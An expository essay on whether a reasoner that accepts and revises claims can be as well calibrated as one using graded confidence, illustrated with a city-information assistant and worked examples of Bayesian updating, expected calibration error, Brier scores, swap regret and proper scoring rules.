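# Graded confidence and accept-and-revise policies as ways to express calibrated uncertainty

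## Two ways to be uncertain

A reasoner with incomplete evidence can express its uncertainty in two ways. It can attach a degree of confidence to each claim, like a weather forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance. Or it can accept some claims outright, withhold judgement on others, and revise when evidence arrives, like a traveller who trusts a guidebook until a locked door shows it to be wrong. Statisticians and many formal epistemologists, who study rational belief mathematically, use degrees of confidence. Researchers in logic, the philosophy of science and artificial intelligence have developed several theories of accepting and revising. A reasoner is well calibrated if its claims turn out to be true as often as it expects. The question is whether a reasoner that accepts and revises can be as well calibrated as one that uses degrees.

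### One assistant, two designs

Suppose an assistant answers factual questions for visitors to a city, and books tickets and plans routes based on its answers. It later receives corrections, some from visitors who found a door locked and some from official notices. One claim it handles is that the city museum opens on Mondays.

In a graded design, the assistant keeps a confidence score for every claim, such as 0.8 for the museum claim. It can show the score to the user or use it to decide whether a booking is worth the risk, and it raises or lowers the score when it receives a correction.

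In a list design, the assistant keeps a list of accepted claims, without confidence numbers, and a rule for changing the list. If "the museum opens on Mondays" is on the list, the assistant answers yes and books a visit. If the list contains neither that claim nor its negation, the assistant abstains. The rule might remove a claim about opening hours when a visitor reports finding the place closed, and restore it when the institution's own website confirms it.

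*Sequential Thresholds* (2013) distinguishes uncertain inferences from uncertain conclusions, and credits the distinction to the philosopher Henry Kyburg. In a list design, the step from evidence to conclusion is risky, but the assistant treats the conclusion as certain until new information leads it to drop that conclusion. In a graded design, every step is strict calculation, and the uncertainty is part of the conclusion, as in "the probability is 0.8". Logicians call the risky kind of inference non-monotonic because adding a premise can remove a conclusion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a woman reads 85° Fahrenheit on her thermometer and concludes that it is warm enough to eat in the garden. Her inference is reasonable, but she drops the conclusion when she learns that somebody had moved the thermometer above the oven where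 her pasta is boiling.

An engineer can also combine the designs. *Rational Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2013) describes systems that assign a degree of belief to a sentence and then apply an acceptance rule, for instance "if it is 99.99% certain, conclude that it is so". The rule that accepts a claim exactly when its degree of belief exceeds a fixed threshold is called the Lockean rule. So an assistant that shows its users only a list of accepted claims may or may not use degrees of belief to produce it.

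### Credence, belief, suspension and acceptance

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jackson's examples in *The relationship between belief and credence* are her own credences of about 0.9999 that 1 + 1 = 2 and about 0.9 that tomorrow will be sunny. Most theorists who work with credences want them to obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states this norm for a finite set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. The credences in the possibilities must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the credence in any claim must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. An assistant with a credence of 0.8 that the museum opens on Mondays must therefore have a credence of 0.2 that it does not.

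Outright belief has no such scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing something, in standard usage, as taking it to be the case or regarding it as true. A person can believe something without thinking about it at the time, and the word does not imply doubt, although "I believe so" often does in everyday English. On this view, a person has three options: to believe a claim, to disbelieve it (believe its negation), or to suspend judgement.

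Suspending on a claim takes more than accepting neither it nor its negation, which is how the epistemologist Roderick Chisholm defined it. As McGrath points out in *Being Neutral*, a rock accepts neither, and nobody would call a rock agnostic. Friedman likewise takes suspension to be an attitude in its own right, not just the absence of belief. The difference matters in practice for the list-keeping assistant, which may have weighed the Monday question and left it open, or may never have considered it. Claims that the assistant weighed and withheld can be logged, so somebody can later check how often they proved true, but there is nothing to check for questions that never came up.

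*Belief, Acceptance, What happens in Groups* quotes the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's definition of acceptance as having or adopting "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p". In Cohen's book, acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing, while belief is an involuntary disposition that ranges from an inkling to a feeling of certainty. Authors use these terms differently, and what Cohen calls belief is closer to credence than to outright belief. In what follows, acceptance means treating a claim as true when answering, reasoning or acting, until something leads to its revision. It has no degrees, and because it concerns how a system uses a claim, the term applies to software as well as people.

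A reasoner may accept a claim in some circumstances and not in others. R. B. Braithwaite proposed in 1946 that accepting a claim means being prepared to act on its truth. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Acceptance*, finds this too strong, because for almost any claim one can invent bizarre circumstances in which nobody would act on it. He ties acceptance to a range of circumstances, such as planning a trip by public transport. Within that range, the reasoner regards the claim as true and does not consider it a suitable thing to bet on. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, reaches a similar view from the theory of practical reasoning, arguing that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another where it is equally relevant. The assistant might accept that the museum opens on Mondays when it suggests a walk past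 the building, but not when it charters a coach.

### Changing a number, changing a list

The standard rule for changing credences is conditionalization, often called updating by Bayes' rule. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.8 that the museum opens on Mondays, and a visitor then reports finding the doors shut last Monday. If the museum does open on Mondays, the probability of such a report is low, say 0.05, but not zero, because the visitor may have gone on a public holiday or to the wrong entrance. If the museum is closed on Mondays, the probability is higher, say 0.6, though not every disappointed visitor writes in. These figures divide the assistant's credence among four possibilities: open or closed on Mondays, each with or without a report.

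| Possibility | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Opens on Mondays, report arrives | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Opens on Mondays, no report | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0 |
| Closed on Mondays, report arrives | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Closed on Mondays, no report | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0 |

The report rules out the two possibilities in which no report arrives, so their credences drop to zero. The other two sum to 0.16, and dividing each by 0.16 makes them sum to 1 again. Their ratio, one to three, stays as it was, because the report is equally compatible with both and gives no reason to shift credence between them. The credence that the museum opens on Mondays has fallen from 0.8 to 0.25. Written as a formula, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

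P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

The assistant then finds Monday hours on the museum's website. Suppose the site would show them with probability 0.9 if the museum opens on Mondays and 0.1 if it does not (the page may be out of date), regardless of what any visitor reported. The same calculation raises the credence back to 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075) = 0.75.

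Over the same week, the list-keeping assistant strikes the claim when the report arrives, abstains for a few days, and restores the claim when it finds the website. Its list is then the same as it was at the start, whereas the graded assistant's confidence ends at 0.75, slightly below its initial 0.8. The textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* gives a similar example involving a person. A physicist believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source, reads about new difficulties in reactor design, and still believes it, though with less confidence. She also believes that her car will stop when she presses the brake, and she stakes her life on that belief every day, which she would not do for fusion. A list of her beliefs would show neither her drop in confidence about fusion nor her greater confidence in the brakes.

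A list design can record such differences in its rule for revising the list. In the theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, a complete list of current beliefs does not adequately describe a reasoner's state; the description must include how the reasoner would change those beliefs on learning something new. After its bad week, the assistant might have the same list as before but a stricter rule, under which one more complaint permanently removes the museum claim. The rule must also settle questions that logic leaves open. Suppose the list contains "the museum opens every working Monday", "last Monday was a working day" and "the visitor went to the right building at the right hour". The door was closed, so at least one of these is false, but we cannot tell which by deduction alone.

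### Where the designs come from

The graded design comes from subjective probability, the view that a probability is somebody's degree of belief. Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability* traces this definition to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published in 1931, after his death. Only the mathematician Émile Borel had anticipated him, in a 1924 review. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave a similar definition in lectures in Paris in 1935, which were published in 1937 and are available in English as *Foresight* (de Finetti 1992). Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* explains that de Finetti rejected the idea that a person's probabilities are guesses about objective ones. On his view, the assistant's 0.8 does not estimate an objective chance that the museum opens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia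 of Philosophy, many later Bayesians treat as secondary the question of when a credence is high enough for outright belief, and Richard Jeffrey argued in 1970 that it was better to drop it.

The list design draws on more varied sources. Karl Popper came to it by asking what makes a theory scientific. Popper (1962), in *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, recalls friends who admired Marx, Freud and Adler and who saw confirming instances everywhere, so that "whatever happened always confirmed" the theory. He concluded that confirmations are easy to find and that a theory should run the risk of failing a test. On this account, science advances as investigators propose conjectures, try to refute them, and keep each one for as long as those attempts fail, without ever assigning it a probability.

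Kyburg, by contrast, defined acceptance in terms of probability. His scheme, described in *Knowledge and Uncertainty* (2013), has two sets of sentences, one for evidence and one for "practical certainties". A sentence enters the second set when its lower probability relative to the evidence (the lowest value the evidence allows) exceeds a chosen level. That level also limits which probabilities are meaningful. According to *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), it makes no sense to use a statistic accepted only at the 0.99 level to bet at odds of 1000 to 1.

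Isaac Levi started from the American pragmatist Charles Peirce. In the model of inquiry Olsson describes in *Knowledge and Inquiry*, an inquirer who believes something sees no serious possibility that it is false, and has no reason to look further until a surprise reopens the question. Under Levi's acceptance rule, the inquirer weighs the information to be gained against the risk of error, and considers only claims consistent with those already accepted. The logic of belief revision, which took its standard form in the AGM theory of 1985, sets conditions on how a set of accepted sentences may change, without using probabilities. Meanwhile, researchers in artificial intelligence were building non-monotonic logics because they believed, as Kyburg puts it, that the human habit of jumping to conclusions might be a valuable ingredient in artificial systems too.

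### What "requires" can mean

Asking whether calibrated uncertainty requires credences can mean asking whether a system must store them, report them, or behave in a way that reveals them. The answers can differ, because a system can do any one of these without the others.

The graded assistant stores a number for each claim and the list-keeping assistant does not, but there are designs in between. *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* borrows Rudolf Carnap's distinction between describing a room as warm, as warmer than another room, and as being at a certain temperature. An assistant could similarly rank its claims without storing numbers, placing those it would give up first at the bottom. Kyburg's scheme is hard to classify because it needs a probability to decide whether to accept a claim, but once the claim is accepted, treats it as simply true.

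Reporting is what the assistant tells the user, which can differ from what it stores. An assistant that stores 0.8 can answer just "yes", so the user never sees the number. The list-keeping assistant can report a number even though no entry on its list has one. If it finds from its log that 95 of the last 100 claims it accepted about opening hours turned out to be correct, it can tell the user "95%".

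An observer could work out an assistant's credences from its choices. Behaviour of this kind is the oldest measure of credence. The lecture notes *Probabilism* use the example of a bet that pays £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Someone with credence x in rain has an expected payoff of x pounds from the bet, so the most they will pay for it indicates x. Ramsey went further in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*. According to its abstract, the note replaces his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability with a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. If credences are whatever numbers make sense of a pattern of choices, a system can have them without storing or reporting any.

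Some choices reveal more about an assistant's confidence than others. Kyburg observes that if the ratio of possible loss to possible gain always lies between 1:3 and 3:1, probabilities of 0.75 and 1 lead to the same actions. Suppose one graded assistant is 0.8 confident that the museum opens on Mondays and another is 0.99 confident. For a booking that gains 1 if the museum is open and loses 3 if it is shut, the first expects to gain 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the second 0.99 − 0.03 = 0.96. Both book, as does an assistant that has the claim on its list, so an observer could not tell the three apart from this choice. If the loss rises to 9, as it might for a coach with no refund, the assistant at 0.8 expects to lose 1 and declines, while the assistant at 0.99 expects to gain 0.9 and books. The list-keeping assistant's choice depends on whether its acceptance of the claim extends to booking coaches.

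## What calibration measures

Calibration is a property of many claims taken together. A single booking cannot show whether a confidence of 0.8 was right, because the museum either opens on Mondays or it does not. A system that reports degrees of confidence is calibrated if, for every confidence level p that it uses, a share p of the claims it makes at that level are true. For example, if the assistant is calibrated, eight in ten of the claims it makes with confidence 0.8 should be true.

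### Bins and calibration error

An evaluator can check this with a reliability diagram. The evaluator sorts the claims into bins by stated confidence, for instance 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and plots one point per bin, with the average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of true claims on the vertical. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) gives the usual formula:

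ECE = sum over all bins of (claims in the bin / all claims) × |share true in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose the assistant states a confidence of 0.8 for 60 claims, of which 42 are true, and 0.6 for 40 claims, of which 28 are true. 70% of the claims are true in both groups, so the assistant is overconfident by 0.1 in the first and underconfident by 0.1 in the second, and its ECE is 0.1. If the evaluator instead uses a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the average confidence is 0.72 and the share true is 0.70, so the ECE falls to 0.02 because the two errors mostly cancel.

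Wide bins can therefore hide miscalibration, but very narrow bins can make even a perfectly calibrated system appear far off. If every claim has its own confidence value, each bin holds one claim, so the share of true claims in it is either 0 or 1. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out the trade-off for forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature. In one example, the forecaster's errors change direction repeatedly, completing fifty cycles across the probability scale, and wide bins average them away. With 5,000 test cases, an evaluator who wants the probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss to sum to at most 10% can use no more than 303 bins.

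Language models tend to report a few round numbers, which makes their calibration harder to measure. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly reported values such as 90, 95 and 100 on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Its ECE differed by up to about 13% between using 10 bins and using 20. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, derive the bins from the data. They pool neighbouring confidence levels wherever the higher level has the lower share of true claims, until the share never falls as confidence rises.

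### Two calibrated systems of unequal worth

Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions. System A assigns 0.9 confidence to its answers on 50 of them and gets 45 right, and assigns 0.6 to the other 50 and gets 30 right. System B assigns 0.75 to all 100 and gets 75 right. Both systems get 75 answers right and have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but only A's confidence levels show a user which answers are more likely to be right.

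The Brier score registers the difference. It is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), averaged over claims, so lower is better. If claims of some kind are true with frequency f and the system states r for each of them, the average penalty is

f × (1 − r)² + (1 − f) × r² = (r − f)² + f × (1 − f)

The last term does not depend on r, so the system gets its best score by stating r = f. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), in 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier became the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

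The same equation splits the score into parts. Group the claims by stated confidence, apply the equation to each group, and average. The first term becomes a calibration error, squared this time instead of absolute. The second is the variation in outcomes that remains within the groups, which Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, call refinement. Refinement equals the variation in the whole set of outcomes, known as uncertainty, minus the resolution, which is the average squared distance between each group's share of true claims and the overall share. Thus:

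Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty (0.75 × 0.25) | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Resolution | 0.15² = 0.0225 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.1875 |

A miscalibrated forecaster can even be better than a calibrated one. Foster and Hart imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. A forecaster who announces 50% every day is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. One who announces 75% on odd days and 25% on even days is always 25 percentage points away from the actual frequency of rain, but has a better score of 0.0625. With hindsight, anyone can correct the second forecaster's record by relabelling 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. Foster and Hart prove that relabelling also works as the forecasts come in. Replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier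 days that had the same forecast lowers the Brier score, in the long run, by at least the original forecaster's calibration error. Relabelling can't improve resolution, because that requires sorting the days better, which takes some knowledge of the weather.

### Calibrated acceptance

An evaluator can check a list of accepted claims, which has no confidence numbers to plot, by comparing the accepted and withheld claims with a threshold t. Accepting a claim is better than withholding it when its probability of being true is above t. Acceptance is calibrated at t if at least a share t of accepted claims and at most a share t of withheld claims are true. On an open question, the withheld claim is the answer the system would have given. On a yes-or-no question, the limit for withheld claims applies to both the claim and its negation. If only five of 100 withheld claims are true, 95 of their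 negations are true, so a system with t = 0.8 should have accepted the negations.

The threshold reflects the stakes. Let a true acceptance earn 1 − t, a false one cost t, and withholding earn 0. The coach booking, which gains 1 or loses 9, is the case t = 0.9 with every payoff multiplied by ten. If a system accepts n claims and a share q of them are true, it earns

n × [q × (1 − t) − (1 − q) × t] = n × (q − t)

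At t = 0.8, System A answers only the 50 questions on which it is 0.9 confident and earns 50 × 0.1 = 5. System B can answer all its questions and lose 5, or answer none and earn 0. It gives every answer the same confidence, so it cannot pick out a more reliable subset.

Now take any policy, and let it accept *a* claims, of which a share q are true, and withhold *w* claims, of which a share r are true. Its score is a × (q − t). Consider two changes that somebody might wish for in hindsight:

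- Turning every acceptance into an abstention changes the score by a × (t − q), which is a gain exactly when q is below t.
- Turning every abstention into an acceptance changes it by w × (r − t), which is a gain exactly when r is above t.

Neither change helps if and only if q is at least t and r is at most t, which is the definition of calibrated acceptance. The gain from making both changes is the sum of their separate gains, so if neither helps alone, making both doesn't help. A policy's swap regret is the largest gain available from changes of this form ("wherever the policy did this, do that instead"). Calibrated acceptance at t is therefore equivalent to zero swap regret under this payoff.

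The second condition matters because a system can satisfy the first by hardly ever answering. Suppose that at t = 0.8 the assistant accepts only five claims, all true and copied from official notices, and withholds 95 others, of which 85 (89%) are true. Accepting the withheld claims would have added 85 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.8 = 9 to its score. An evaluator can discover this only by grading the withheld answers. The assistant should also commit to those answers before it decides whether to withhold them, because otherwise it could attach a poor guess to every abstention and make its caution look justified.

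Like ordinary calibration, calibrated acceptance does not measure usefulness. System B meets the definition at t = 0.8 by withholding everything, since 75% is below 80%, and it scores zero. The definition is also coarser than calibration of the underlying confidence. Suppose a system accepts 50 claims at a confidence of 0.95, all true, and 50 at 0.85, of which 35 are true. Together, 85% are true, so acceptance is calibrated at 0.8. But only 70% of the second group is true, and withholding that group would have raised the score from 5 to 10. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) draws this distinction in general terms. Standard swap regret compares policies that change every instance of an action in the same way, whereas the paper's stronger notion lets the change depend on the forecast behind the action. If accepted claims are listed without confidences, an evaluator would need another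 way to split them, such as by topic or source.

### Calibration measures built for decisions

Swap regret also links acceptance to calibration in the graded sense. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who acts on them as if they were true probabilities has any swap regret, whatever the available actions and payoffs. Calibrated acceptance requires this for only one decision at one threshold. Every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of such threshold payoffs. For their stronger notion of regret, Foster and Hart prove that any decision problem generates a proper scoring rule under which the calibration error exactly equals the regret of acting on the forecasts.

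This result suggests measuring miscalibration by the losses it can cause. The Calibration Decision Loss, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, is the largest loss that trusting a forecaster can cause in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) presents it as the natural measure for a person who uses a chance of rain to make a decision. Unlike ECE, it is in units of payoff, so a user can tell how much harm a given level of miscalibration could do.

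Nobody can estimate this loss reliably from a finite record. Bairaktari and colleagues give the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No forecast value occurs twice, so in hindsight one could swap each forecast for the actual outcome, and the measured loss is at least 1/9 however long the record is. Some researchers respond by allowing only certain swaps. Bairaktari and colleagues allow all swaps but have the user round each forecast to a suitable precision before acting on it. They prove that their measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, then bounds the regret in every decision and can be estimated from a sample with nearly the smallest possible error. The guarantee that an evaluator can check from data therefore applies to decisions based on rounded forecasts, not exact ones.

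A user who faces one known decision needs less than full calibration. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that taking forecasts at face value is the best policy in the worst case if they pass one calibration test for each available action. Each test requires the average forecast to match the frequency of the outcome across the cases where the forecast recommends that action. Accepting or withholding claims at a threshold t requires two tests. Forecasts that pass both also give calibrated acceptance, because the average confidence is at least t among accepted claims and at most t among withheld ones.

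### Three things to calibrate in a language model

Claims about whether a language model is calibrated can be about three quantities, which roughly match the earlier distinction between what a system stores, what it reports and what its behaviour shows.

A model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. During its initial training, it learns to minimise the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, on a large body of text. This rewards it for matching the frequencies of words in that text, which can differ from how often the resulting claims are true. If nine in ten old travel pages state that a museum opens on Mondays, a model that predicts such pages well gives "open" a probability near 0.9, even if the museum has since changed its hours. The model also divides its probability among "open", "yes" and every other way of giving the same answer. On multiple-choice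 questions, it can answer with a single letter, so an evaluator can compare that letter's probability with how often such answers are right.

Stated confidence is a number the model writes in its answer, such as "90% sure". The model generates this number as it generates any other text, and it need not equal the probability the model assigned to the answer's words.

Finally, the model answers some questions and declines others. An evaluator needs a threshold to judge these decisions with the test for calibrated acceptance. A model might give its answer a text probability of 0.55, write that it is 95% sure, and answer every question it receives. A finding about one of these three is not by itself evidence about the other two, so a language model's measured calibration depends on which one an experiment records.

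### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster who knows nothing about today's weather can be calibrated by always announcing the long-run frequency of rain. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) showed that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that frequency. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the weather and may try to make the forecaster fail. Nature can defeat any fixed rule that doesn't use chance by sending rain exactly when the rule gives less than 50%, so that every low forecast precedes rain and every high one precedes a dry day. But a forecaster who randomises can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as desired, whatever weather Nature picks.

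Hart (2022) gives a short proof in *Calibrated Forecasts*. Each day, a "rainmaker" chooses rain or no rain while the forecaster chooses one of N evenly spaced probabilities. Both know the full history, but neither sees the other's choice for that day.

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including any use of chance. The forecaster could work out each day's probability of rain and announce the nearest of the N values. Rounding would add at most 1/(2N) to the calibration error, and luck over T days would add at most half the square root of N/T on average.
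2. The game is finite, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. The theorem implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to each strategy of the rainmaker, then some single randomised strategy is good against all of them.

With ten possible forecasts and 1,000 days, both amounts are 0.05, so the forecaster can guarantee an expected error of at most 0.1. The strategy uses only the record of past forecasts and outcomes. Hart recalls that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that the paper was published seven years after the technical report.

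Anyone who acts on calibrated forecasts has no swap regret, so calibrated acceptance is as easy to achieve as calibrated forecasting, up to a small error. Calibration is harder when a forecaster must spread probability over many possible outcomes. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites two results from 2025 showing that the number of rounds needed can then grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For yes-or-no claims, though, a good calibration score is not evidence of expertise, and Foster and Hart conclude that one should test experts by the Brier score.

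### What calibration is worth

The statistician Dawid raised a different doubt in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). He proved that a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run if they learn each day's outcome before making the next forecast. Each forecast is already the forecaster's expectation given everything known so far, so the forecaster must believe that the errors will average out.

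No amount of contrary evidence reduces a forecaster's certainty of being calibrated. Suppose a forecaster names a median for each day's maximum temperature in Denver, a value the temperature is equally likely to fall above or below, and 80% of the days turn out hotter than their medians. The forecaster's own probabilities treat these results as independent tosses of a fair coin, so the forecaster still gives tomorrow an even chance of being hotter than its median. Dawid found this hard to accept, because no realistic forecaster is so sure of being calibrated, and he thought rational people should not give probability zero to something that may well happen.

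In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued from the theorem that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another, since every coherent forecaster is sure of achieving it. He also argued that calibration is an improper score in the short run, so forecasters can have a reason to announce probabilities they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster has said 70% ten times and been right six times, one fewer than expected, and the next event is 99% likely. If the forecaster announces 70% again, they can expect to reduce the gap between predicted and actual successes from 1 to about 0.71. An honest 99% leaves the old gap in place and adds about 0.02. Under the Brier score, announcing 70% instead of 99% raises the expected penalty on that forecast from about 0.01 to 0.09.

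Dawid's version of calibration is a stricter test than a reliability diagram. His theorem covers every set of test days chosen using only information available beforehand. For example, he suggests checking only the days that follow a rainy day. In Foster and Hart's example, where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always announces 50% fails this check because those days are all dry. Requiring calibration on many such sets therefore tests some of the knowledge that the plain measure leaves out.

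In a comment printed with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane denied that there was a paradox. The probabilities that the theorem assumes require a forecaster to anticipate every future observation and discovery and decide in advance how to respond to each. Nobody can do that, and a forecaster who had done it would have no reason to abandon the plan after seeing a record it already covered. Also, no finite record can contradict a prediction about the infinite long run.

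Dawid proposed that forecasters treat their own probabilities as provisional. Doctors who use a statistical program for diagnosis rely on it while it seems to work, and modify or discard it when its predictions clearly conflict with what happens. Dawid argued that a forecaster should do the same with a whole probability distribution, although replacing it in this way breaks the rules of coherence. Such a forecaster gives a probability of rain tomorrow, but accepts the model that produces it and drops that model if it fails. Dawid admitted that he could find no clear principles for when to drop a model, and no guarantee that a forecaster who did so would be better calibrated than one who stayed coherent.

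## Why a policy for every threshold amounts to a credence

A list of accepted claims reflects one threshold. If the same reasoner also had a policy for every other threshold, its acceptances would contain as much information as a degree of confidence, and an evaluator could score them the same way. One can show this by adding up the payoff from accepting a claim across all thresholds.

### From a penalty to a threshold

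Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points, and an abstention earns nothing. If the assistant has a probability p of being right, it can expect an answer to earn

p − (1 − p) × L = p × (1 + L) − L

This is positive exactly when p is above L / (1 + L), so that is the threshold t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. Dividing all the payoffs by 1 + L turns them into the earlier ones, 1 − t for a true acceptance and −t for a false one. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so it is the same for winning $1 or losing $3 as for winning $1,000 or losing $3,000.

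Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. The machine picks the most probable reading and rejects the item, perhaps passing it to a clerk, if that reading's probability is below t. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) shows how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone, without checking any answers. Suppose the machine rejects an extra 10% of all items when the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.91. Each of those items had about a 10% chance of being wrong, so rejecting them lowers the error rate by about one percentage point. Adding up these reductions for all thresholds above t gives the error rate at t.

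The calculation works only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. On remote-sensing images, a separate threshold for each class did better. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that moving a poorly calibrated system's threshold to wherever it works best amounts to recalibrating the system.

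A single decision, like the earlier museum booking, doesn't show whether a system's confidence is 0.8 or 0.99, and a system that only ever faces that decision doesn't need to know. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) points out that it is easier to work out which side of a threshold a probability lies on than to work out the probability itself. But the paper also describes two people with different thresholds. A fisherman, who could lose his equipment in a storm, stays in port if the probability of a storm is above 0.25. A restaurant owner, who loses customers by cutting staff needlessly, cuts staff only if it is above 0.75. If the probability is 0.4, the fisherman should stay in port and the owner should hire a full staff, so neither "storm" nor "no storm" is the right verdict for both.

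### Adding up the thresholds

Suppose somebody asks the assistant about the museum claim at every threshold from 0 to 1, and it accepts at every threshold below some number q and at none above. Then q, its switching point, is the share of thresholds at which it accepts. An observer can find q by repeatedly halving the range. If the assistant accepts at 0.5 and 0.75 but withholds at 0.875 and 0.8125, then q is between 0.75 and 0.8125. Ten such questions narrow the range to less than 0.001.

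Accepting a claim at a very low threshold hardly resembles believing it. Accepting "the museum opens on Mondays" at t = 0.1 is like walking past the museum on the way to lunch, when little is lost if it is closed. The observer can avoid such cases by asking about the negation. Accepting "the museum is closed on Mondays" at 0.9 earns 0.1 if the museum is closed and loses 0.9 if it is open, which are the payoffs of accepting "the museum opens on Mondays" at 0.1 with the signs reversed. If an assistant treats the two as opposite sides of one bet, the observer can therefore ask about both the claim and its negation and use only thresholds from 0.5 to 1.

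Let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Accepting at threshold t then earns y − t. Summing this over all thresholds from 0 to q, by integration, gives a total of

q × y − q²/2

Because y is 0 or 1, y² equals y, and so

y − (y − q)² = 2 × q × y − q²

The total is therefore half of y − (y − q)². The squared term is the Brier penalty for a stated confidence of q, and the other term depends only on whether the claim is true. The assistant therefore receives a Brier score, in the form of a reward, without stating a number. With q = 0.8, it earns 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48 if the museum opens on Mondays and −0.32 if it does not. These match the results from the Brier formula, which are half of 1 − 0.04 and half of 0 − 0.64.

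The sum also shows why a reasoner does best by switching at its actual credence. Suppose the assistant's credence is 0.8 but it accepts at every threshold up to 0.9. At each threshold between 0.8 and 0.9, it expects to lose the threshold minus 0.8. These losses average 0.05 over an interval of length 0.1, so they total 0.005, which is half the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.8.

An evaluator can draw a reliability diagram for a reasoner that only accepts and withholds, by sorting its claims by switching point. Checking each threshold separately can miss errors in its confidence. Take the earlier system with 50 claims at 0.95, all true, and 50 at 0.85, of which 35 are true. Below 0.85 it accepts everything, and 85% is true. From 0.85 to 0.95 it accepts only the first group, all true. Above 0.95 it withholds everything. Its acceptance is calibrated at every threshold, yet its confidence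 is wrong in both groups. The evaluator finds the error by noticing that the system stopped accepting the second group at 0.85, although only 70% of it was true.

### Weighting the thresholds

The Brier score counts all thresholds equally, and other proper scoring rules weight them differently. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, compare each decision with that of somebody who knows the outcome. For a switching point or forecast q, the loss at threshold t is

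- t if q is above t and the claim is false, which makes the acceptance a mistake
- 1 − t if q is not above t and the claim is true, so that the reasoner missed a chance
- 0 otherwise.

Subject to technical conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of these losses, and any non-negative weights produce a proper scoring rule. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace the theorem to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and Savage in 1971, and credit its most general form to Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*.

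If every threshold has a weight of 1, the losses add up to (1 − q)²/2 for a true claim and q²/2 for a false one, which is half the Brier score. A weight of 1/(t × (1 − t)) gives the logarithmic score. For a true claim, this weight turns the loss of 1 − t into 1/t, and summing from q to 1 gives −ln q. For a false claim, the sum is −ln(1 − q). At q = 0.8, the penalty is about 0.22 if the claim is true and 1.61 if it is false. This calculation has to use losses because the weighted rewards for accepting a true claim would include the sum of 1/t from zero, which is infinite.

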